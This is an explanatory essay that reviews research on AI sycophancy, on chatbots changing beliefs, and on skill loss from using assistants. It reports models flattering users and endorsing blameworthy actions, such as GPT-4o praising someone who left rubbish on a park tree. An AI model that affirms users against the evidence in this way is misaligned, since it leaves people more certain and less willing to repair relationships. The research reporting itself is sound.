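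Outside the clinic, it is hard to separate starting a belief from strengthening one. If Priya was 30% sure that her manager was pushing her aside before she talked to the assistant, and 90% sure afterward, the idea was hers but most of her confidence came from the conversation. Under the Vanderbilt categories, the assistant would count only as an amplifier, but the added confidence might lead her to resign over a suspicion she might otherwise have done nothing about.

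To separate the three explanations, researchers need dated evidence of what people believed before their first conversation, such as the job applications and the crossbow receipt in Chail's case. They also need to compare users with similar people who used no chatbot or a less agreeable one. Following the same users through a change of model would also help. If false beliefs became more common after a sycophantic update and less common after it was withdrawn, attraction alone would be a poor explanation. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, who for now depend largely on records that users donate.

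## Do conversations with chatbots make beliefs more accurate or less?

Conversations with chatbots can make beliefs more accurate or less. Chatbots that confront people with specific evidence have weakened false beliefs about conspiracies, while chatbots instructed to agree have made people surer of what they already thought. Experiments have found conflicting effects for chatbots with no special instructions.

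Unlike chat logs, experiments can show a chatbot's effects, because researchers randomly assign people to use it, a different chatbot or none, and then compare the groups. But researchers can measure accuracy only when they know the right answer. Many experiments instead measure how confident people are or how extreme their opinions become, and someone can become more confident for good reasons.

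### How often assistants agree

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for social sycophancy. They define this as affirming the user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can do this while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling someone who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

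Human replies to about 3,000 requests for advice endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time on average, if the 48% difference is in percentage points, as it appears to be.

The next test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. In an example from The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

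The 51% shows that models often side with someone whom most readers would blame. It doesn't measure how much more lenient models are than people about conflicts in general, because the researchers chose only posts where the human rate was zero. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as lying about having sent a document.

There is no single rate of sycophancy, because each test counts something different. Batista and Griffiths cite a test on factual questions in which users stated a wrong answer as their opinion. Models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

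Newer models may be less sycophantic, though the figures come from the companies that make them. In *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI says that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in GPT-5. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that Opus 4.8 improved on this again. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, and even the least sycophantic model affirmed users far more often than people did.

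### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being on the side that readers had blamed in a conflict from the Reddit forum. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower the endorsed group scored on scales from 1 to 7.

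| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Three quarters of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement. The tone and the label did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

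Participants rated the endorsing replies as better and trusted their source more. In the live chat, they were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions. (The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues left out the experiment with labels, so reports based on it give 1,604 participants.)

In the imagined conflicts, participants who came to feel more in the right moved away from the readers' verdict. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was right, so the experiment measured how sure participants felt, but not whether they were wrong. A participant whose sister really had behaved badly, for example, might have been correct to feel more sure.

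The comparison may also overstate the effect of agreement. The other chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference could come from people becoming less sure after criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a neutral chatbot, and say that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which they made by using a second model to remove affirming language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or make them worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so both sets of findings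 can be right. But the results of this experiment suggest that a study that compares a sycophantic chatbot only with a disapproving one may overstate the harm that agreement does.

### Agreement and political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on how conversations with chatbots affect political views. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to affirm their view, told to question it, or given no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

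The affirming chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less so. People who talked to an affirming chatbot also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People thought the affirming chatbots were unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased, so it was hard for them to notice which was influencing them.

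Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the same work reports that chatbots without special instructions had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments therefore show what happens when someone sets a chatbot to agree, and provide less evidence about everyday use. Also, an extreme opinion on gun control is not a factual error like a wrong date.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed with it. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is consistent with the Bayesian model in which a chatbot misleads a careful user by choosing which true facts to report.

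### A puzzle with a right answer

Batista and Griffiths could measure accuracy directly because they used a puzzle, adapted from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by 2".

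Each participant stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. This continued for three rounds. Every new sequence was meant to fit the true rule, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose it. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Another chatbot took random even numbers from a list, regardless of the guess. The default chatbot had instructions to run the game but none about which sequences to choose.

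| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot was instructed to praise participants but told nothing about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The default chatbot did no better than one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The default chatbot's users became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong.

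Most people given random sequences also failed to find the answer, but their confidence fell so far that many must have realised they had failed, and someone who realises that can keep looking.

The contradicting chatbot helped much less than the random one, and the contradicting chatbot's advantage over the confirming one could have been due to chance. A chatbot that always contradicts the user still selects evidence based on what she thinks. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2", but she can switch to "even numbers that increase" and still be wrong. Random even numbers usually don't increase, so they would rule out that guess too.

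The puzzle was abstract, participants had little at stake, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. The chatbot also controlled nearly all the evidence. Participants could test a sequence only through the chatbot, whereas someone who wonders whether coffee causes skipped heartbeats can stop drinking it and see what happens.

### When a sycophantic chatbot still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with someone else, how to invest, and how to revise a probability after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed the decision with either the ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic version, or went straight to their final choice.

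The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the participant's leaning than one against it, and it used flattering language in every task. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary) closer together than they did without a chatbot. In tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain that would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to roughly the 55th.

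Few specialists saw this coming. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

This is probably because even agreeable advice contained something new. The chatbot gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones, so nearly four in ten arguments were still opposing. Someone who has thought of only one side can learn a lot from these. The more sycophantic version reduced the benefit, but it did not measurably push people further apart than having no chatbot.

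Participants also had a full description of each task, so they did not depend on the chatbot for the facts. In Batista and Griffiths's puzzle, the chatbot's choice of examples was almost the only evidence. This difference may be why an agreeable chatbot helped Conlon and Schwardmann's participants and a default one did so badly in the puzzle. A user who asks about a mortgage with the bank's terms in front of her is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, while someone who asks what her partner meant by a text message may be closer to the people solving the puzzle.

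Bringing people's views closer together does not always make those views more accurate, since one side may have been right. The kind of question also matters, and none of these participants asked the chatbot to judge a marriage or told it a secret they had shared with nobody else.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that chatbots can improve beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists had argued that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs, so believers on some level want to believe them. Costello and colleagues wrote that, if so, changing believers' minds with facts should be "virtually impossible", but they suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the facts were too general.

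Each of 2,190 believers described a conspiracy theory they accepted and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that specific evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. If everyone's belief had fallen by a fifth, a person who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would have ended at 64 and still been a believer. The psychologist Robbie Sutton told Science News that the needs behind such beliefs remain, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves the eater hungry. He could be right about the needs, but the fall in belief is hard to reconcile with the claim that believers ignore evidence.

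Later studies have found similar effects. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, confidence in a health conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points after a dialogue and rose by less than 1 point in the control group, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. About 12% of people who talked to the chatbot moved from belief to scepticism, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a reduction in beliefs that have a long history of prejudice behind them.

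Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect also occurred when participants thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that it doesn't depend on trust in machines. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote both this study and the one on antisemitic theories, so neither is a fully independent replication.

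*Just the Facts (2026)* compares versions of the chatbot to find out what made the original conversation work. One had instructions to inform people without trying to persuade them, and another gave much shorter replies. A third tried to persuade them without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still said the theory was false. This third version should have worked too if friendly attention or confident contradiction were enough.

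The researchers also checked whether the way belief was measured affected the results. In the original study, participants explained their evidence, then rated their belief in an AI-written statement that included it. Someone might lower her rating because one detail had turned out to be false, while believing in the conspiracy as much as before. So one version left the evidence out of the statement, and another asked for the rating before participants explained their evidence.

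An earlier version of *Just the facts*, which tested eight forms of the conversation on 1,297 participants, reports that the effect survived most of the changes. It favours the explanation in its title, that the facts produce the effect. Pennycook drew the same conclusion from the original study, telling MIT Sloan that evidence matters much more than researchers had thought, provided it relates to what people actually believe.

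### Persuasion works in both directions

Specific facts aimed at what a person thinks weakened conspiracy beliefs, but in Rathje and colleagues' experiments such facts also made political opinions more extreme. Facts can move people towards the truth or away from it, depending on how the chatbot selects them. MIT Sloan reports that Costello, Pennycook and Rand themselves warned that someone could use the same technology to spread conspiracy theories.

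*AI-Supported Information Seeking (2026)* shows that AI search results can easily shift people's attitudes in either direction. Participants received results that, at random, favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the results strongly affected people's attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect. Since the policy was the same for everyone, a change of mind was no sign that the chatbot's account was fair.

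Many people had not heard much about ranked-choice voting, which may have made them easier to persuade. A user who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar treatment or a local planning dispute is in a similar position, because she knows few facts to check the answer against.

### How people decide whether to defer

Accurate chatbots do more good if people trust them more than inaccurate ones. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found little sign that people make this distinction. They gave participants everyday moral dilemmas, followed by advice, and measured whether the participants changed their judgements.

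In the first of three studies, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but found both equally persuasive. In the second, participants talked to a real language model, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they found it affected how much it persuaded them. In the third, adding good reasons to a recommendation did not make it more persuasive, but adding absurd ones may have made it less so.

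Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to each response separately, by asking whether the advice seems good enough. This would lead them to reject an absurd answer but not a fluent, plausible one from a source that had often been wrong. A chatbot's mistakes are most likely to be fluent and plausible.

These participants did not defer in the way the track-record argument recommends. But they may have had some reason to ignore track records, because it is unclear what a good one would be for moral dilemmas. People might pay more attention to past performance on questions about medicines.

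It is also unclear why reasons mattered so little here when evidence seems to have mattered so much in the conspiracy dialogues. Perhaps a bare recommendation is enough to sway someone undecided about a small dilemma, while a person who has believed in a conspiracy for years will want to know what is wrong with her evidence. Nobody has tested the two cases together.

### Following the evidence or following the user

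The experiments are easier to understand if one distinguishes cases where the chatbot supports the user's view, opposes it, or takes whichever position the evidence supports.

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 60 of them are right. Each then talks to a chatbot, and those whose answer differs from the chatbot's each have a one in five chance of changing their mind.

- If the chatbot always agrees, nobody switches. There are still 60 right answers, and everyone is probably more confident.
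- If it always disagrees, 12 people give up a right answer and 8 give up a wrong one, which leaves 56 right.
- If it follows the evidence and is right 90% of the time, whatever the user thinks, about 1 person gives up a right answer and 7 give up a wrong one. About 66 are then right.

The three chatbots are equally persuasive when they disagree, but only the last improves accuracy. Its advantage depends on it being better informed than the users. If it were right only half the time, about 58 users would end up with the right answer, fewer than with the chatbot that simply agreed.

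If all 100 people start out wrong, as researchers assume in the conspiracy dialogues, the chatbot that always disagrees corrects 20 of them and the one that follows the evidence corrects 18. An experiment on false beliefs alone therefore cannot show that a chatbot is good at telling true beliefs from false ones. To show that, researchers would also need to test it on people whose unpopular beliefs are correct.

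Ordinary assistants combine these tendencies. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports Cheng and colleagues' results alongside an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that AI tends to move users towards mainstream and expert opinion. Both can be true of one assistant, because its training data includes information about vaccines but not about a user's quarrel with her sister. In a sample of a million conversations, Anthropic found the most sycophancy in relationship advice.

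Users' preferences may push assistants towards agreement, but the evidence is mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots on a personal problem, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline. The baseline already flattered people, so they may not have wanted more flattery. The results may also differ because people want different things from a conversation about investments than from one about a friend.

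### Three weeks of conversations

Almost all these experiments involve one short conversation, or several on unrelated tasks. By contrast, Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness who reportedly spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot as he became deluded. Short experiments could miss harm that builds up over time. They could also overstate harm if users later become bored with flattery or learn to discount it.

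The main exception is a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 Americans. People in three groups had 12 conversations each about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers picked topics on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, though they were more certain than people who used the challenging one. Certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, and the sycophantic group showed no less intellectual humility than the neutral group. This is evidence against a steady rise in confidence among ordinary users.

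People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot and said they were more likely to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions than the neutral group was (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). If a user talks to her friends as often as before but stops bringing them her problems, she loses a check on her beliefs, and certainty ratings would not show that loss.

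The study did not measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate. It also reset the chatbot's history after every conversation, so only the user could remember a shared frame from one session to the next. Priya would have had to tell the chatbot about "quiet sidelining" each time, whereas an assistant with memory could have raised it first.

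## Do people judge worse when the assistant is taken away?

People who practise a new skill with an assistant often do worse once it is taken away than people who practised alone. The evidence that people lose skills they already have is much weaker, and very little research has tested whether they get worse at judging what is true.

### How to test for a lost ability

Suppose a class can solve 50% of a set of maths problems. Half the class then practises with an assistant and solves 80% with its help. When the teacher removes it, they solve 55%, which is still better than when they started. To find out whether the assistant harmed their learning, the teacher has to compare them with the half who practised alone. If those pupils now solve 65%, the assistant's users have missed out on ten percentage points of improvement. They would have lost an ability only if they had fallen below 50% and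 the others had not.

A study that can detect this has four steps:

1. Test everyone without an assistant.
2. Give an assistant to some people, chosen at random, while the rest do the same work alone.
3. Take the assistant away.
4. Test everyone again without it, and compare the two groups.

People can lose the gains an assistant gave them without becoming less skilled than they were before using it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped non-technical consultants with data science, but the improvement did not last once they lost access. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", which adds strength only while it is worn.

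People's reports about their own thinking can't show whether they judge worse without the assistant, either. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, raises the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students delegate work, become less able to do it, and so delegate more. But a student who thinks less while using AI may still be able to do the work alone. Usage records are also limited because, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the large datasets on everyday AI use contain millions of observations but no learning outcomes. The experiments do measure learning, but in about a thousand people at most.

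### Skills that learners never acquire

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. While practising maths, some students had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, others had a tutoring version with instructions meant to protect learning, and a third group had no AI. PsyPost reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part, over four 90-minute sessions.

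The ordinary chatbot raised grades during practice by 48%. After losing access, its users got grades 17% lower than students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a "crutch" during practice. The students were practising material from their current course, so they most likely learned less of it rather than forgetting maths they already knew.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar effect among 52 software engineers, most of them junior. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

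The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code does not work. Engineers need this skill to catch an assistant's mistakes, so those who had relied on the assistant were also less prepared to check it. The engineers knew a quiz was coming, and people who don't expect one might make even less effort to learn.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) found less harm in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. For part of the session, some could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, in return for a deduction from their score. After the button disappeared, all the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered help for a small deduction took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who never had the button. Every group had become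 faster and more accurate per minute since the start, so nobody seems to have lost a skill. The small-deduction group improved less, though the evidence for this difference was weak.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* provides some evidence from outside experiments. It followed students on a commercial maths platform before and after ChatGPT arrived. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the study covered 3.2 million interactions over ten years and found that students began to spend much less time on problems that AI could easily solve. They later did worse on supervised questions about what they should have learned. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes could have contributed, but the study covers far more people and a much longer period than the trials.

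### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested adults on skills that most of them had learned at school. In three experiments, some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

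| Task | People analysed | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Skipped: had AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with an assistant could pass that threshold without understanding fractions, so the AI group may have kept more weak participants. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on an unaided pretest. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

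Fifteen minutes is probably too short for anyone to forget how to subtract fractions. Some of the gap came from people giving up, but not all of it, because in the second experiment the AI group also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted (about 79%, compared with about 83% for the others). The AI group had also practiced less just before the test.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Instant answers could make unaided work feel slow, and people who never struggle with a problem may not find out what they are capable of. Either could matter in daily life, but participants' pay did not depend on their answers. They also took the test immediately, so the effect might disappear by the next morning.

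### Skills that experts already have

The main evidence that people can lose an established skill comes from a study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. According to The Hospitalist, each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

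The drop is worrying, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Patients or working conditions may have changed over the same period, and the doctors may have chosen to use AI more with some kinds of patients than with others. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

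*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

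The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group's performance from before they had the AI to after it was taken away. The results for the experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the one in Poland, but they do not rule out a smaller one.

This trial had no group without AI either. This matters less for experienced doctors, because their skill should be fairly stable. Less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, so unchanged performance could mean that they missed some learning. However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later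 did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. Their evidence comes from the past records of only six doctors.

### The MIT essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is often cited as evidence that chatbots weaken thinking. Its 54 participants wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them.

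In a comment on that study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) dispute much of the interpretation. They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants. They also point out that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or attention, not necessarily less mental effort. One would also expect participants to have trouble quoting sentences that ChatGPT had written, so this trouble does not show that they had become worse at writing or remembering.

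Only the fourth session tested what happened without the assistant, and only 18 people attended it. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and those who had written alone switched to ChatGPT, so no group wrote alone throughout. Participants also returned to topics they had already written about, which could have affected the results. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in this session. The study gives reasons to investigate further but does not establish that anyone lost an ability.

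### Too little confidence or too much?

Someone can keep a skill but stop trusting it, as Osler felt she had after talking to chatbots. Researchers could test for this by asking people to predict their scores before each unaided test. If the predictions fell over several months while the scores stayed the same, people would have lost confidence but not skill.

The available evidence mostly shows that people who have used AI are overconfident. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the Turkish trial were too optimistic about their learning. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an assistant did not reliably do better than people who never had one, but they rated their unaided success higher. Users who did best with the assistant's help tended to do worse alone.

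Wu and colleagues found that performance with help was misleading in another way. When they predicted people's final results from their mid-session results, they overestimated those who had asked for help and underestimated those who had not. A learner who judges her ability by what she achieves with an assistant could make the same mistake, and would then see no reason to practise alone.

### Getting help without handing over the work

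In the Turkish trial, the tutoring version of GPT-4 largely removed the harm. Students who used it had practice grades 127% higher than students without AI, and after losing access they did only slightly worse than those students, if at all. This is good evidence that design matters, because the researchers assigned students to the versions. But the tutor's large benefit during practice was not matched by a comparable benefit afterwards.

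How people use an ordinary assistant may matter as well. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the engineers and identified six ways of using the assistant:

- Three involved asking conceptual questions or asking for explanations, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. The highest average belonged to people who had the assistant write code and then made sure they understood it.
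- The other three involved handing over most of the coding or debugging, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%.

People chose these habits themselves, and curious or capable people may simply be more likely to ask for explanations. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants who had access to the assistant but said they did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had access. Access to an assistant they didn't use presumably did not make them better at fractions, so people who were already good at fractions were probably more likely to choose not to use it. Shen and Tamkin's averages are also based on only a few people each, because half of the 52 engineers were divided among six patterns.

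Wu and colleagues' results suggest why the habits might matter. The time people spent working on each puzzle alone predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked for help did not, once the researchers accounted for that time and for starting ability. Someone who struggles with a puzzle for a minute before asking may therefore learn more than someone who asks at once, even if both ask equally often.

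Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, linked the practice records of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI alongside their own practice and excluding people who used it instead of practising. An assistant can also teach better than some alternatives. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed in-class active learning.

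### Telling real news from fake

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether people get worse at judging claims. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people decided whether news pictures and headlines were real or AI-generated. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

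The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items it discussed. But people were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0 on the new items that followed. Nearly all of this decline was in spotting fakes.

The judgements at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting ability, because participants had spent two weeks away from the chatbot. Accuracy on these judgements fell by 6.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. The larger fall came near the end of a 40-minute session, and Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness may have contributed. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study cannot show whether people without it would have declined too.

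The results do support the more modest claim in the title. Participants had repeated conversations about why particular items were fake and did not get measurably better at recognising others. So a chatbot may talk someone out of one false belief, as in the conspiracy experiments, without leaving them better prepared for the next. Participants tended to be more accurate at the start of sessions if their chatbot had asked guiding questions, and less accurate if it had given the answer immediately. But the researchers compared many conversational strategies and did not assign them at random, so this is only a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

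### From fractions to friendships

Most people who ask an assistant about a marriage or a friendship are adults who have judged other people's behaviour for decades. They are more like the experienced doctors than the students in Turkey, and the evidence that experienced people lose skills is weak. A 14-year-old who asks an assistant about every quarrel is more like the students, since she is still learning to tell a careless remark from a hostile one. It is reasonable to worry that she will learn this more slowly, but none of these trials tested it.

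Some skills may also fade faster than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research on pilots in which automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Working out why a friend has gone quiet is more like diagnosing a failure than flying by hand, so that ability may weaken too. But the comparison is only suggestive, because pilots have instruments and procedures to guide them.

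Liu and colleagues' finding about giving up may apply more easily to beliefs about one's own life. Checking such a belief often takes more effort than checking a sum, because it can mean making an awkward phone call or waiting several weeks to see what happens. Someone used to instant answers might not bother. Liu and colleagues also showed participants the correct solution after each mistake, but nobody does this for a person who has misjudged her sister.

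A test taken without the assistant could also miss that someone depends on it to check their beliefs. The man who thinks his friend is drifting away might do very well on a reasoning test and still never ask the friend about it.

A better test would use problems like the ones people bring to assistants, but that have right answers. Researchers could write accounts of real disputes, leave out a fact that changes who was to blame, and ask people what they would want to know before taking sides. They could score how often people asked about the missing fact, before and after several months with or without an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study already included a group without a chatbot, so a longer version could add this test at the beginning and end.

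## How can one tell whether a shared frame still tracks reality?

A shared frame tracks reality if it would have been different had the facts been different. Priya and her assistant came to take it for granted that her manager was sidelining her, and she can't check his intentions directly. She can ask whether her beliefs fit together, though this is the weakest sign. She can also ask whether she would have dropped them if they were false, whether they have any support that couldn't have gone wrong in the same way, whether she could have predicted which way the conversation would move her, and how she responds to other people's objections.

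### A consistent story

A story can be coherent without being true. In Priya's story, she corrected her manager's figures in March, he felt threatened, and he stopped inviting her to meetings. A story in which he was grateful for the correction and the meetings were for budget holders is just as coherent, and at most one of the two can be true.

Contradictions are still worth finding, because someone who believes two incompatible things is wrong about at least one of them. But the absence of contradictions is weaker evidence that a story is true when an assistant has helped to build it. Language models are very good at linking two remarks, as Priya's assistant did with March and the meetings, and they can do it whether or not the two are really connected.

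Some philosophers have expected more from coherence. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) contrasts the statistician Bruno de Finetti with the philosopher Donald Davidson. De Finetti held that probabilities are only degrees of belief, and he compared objective probability to fairies and witches. Davidson rejected the division between beliefs and raw facts, and concluded that there is no gap between belief and world. He may be right that nobody could be wrong about nearly everything, but Priya could still be wrong about her manager's motive while being right about hundreds of other things in her office.

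### Would she have believed it anyway?

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity.

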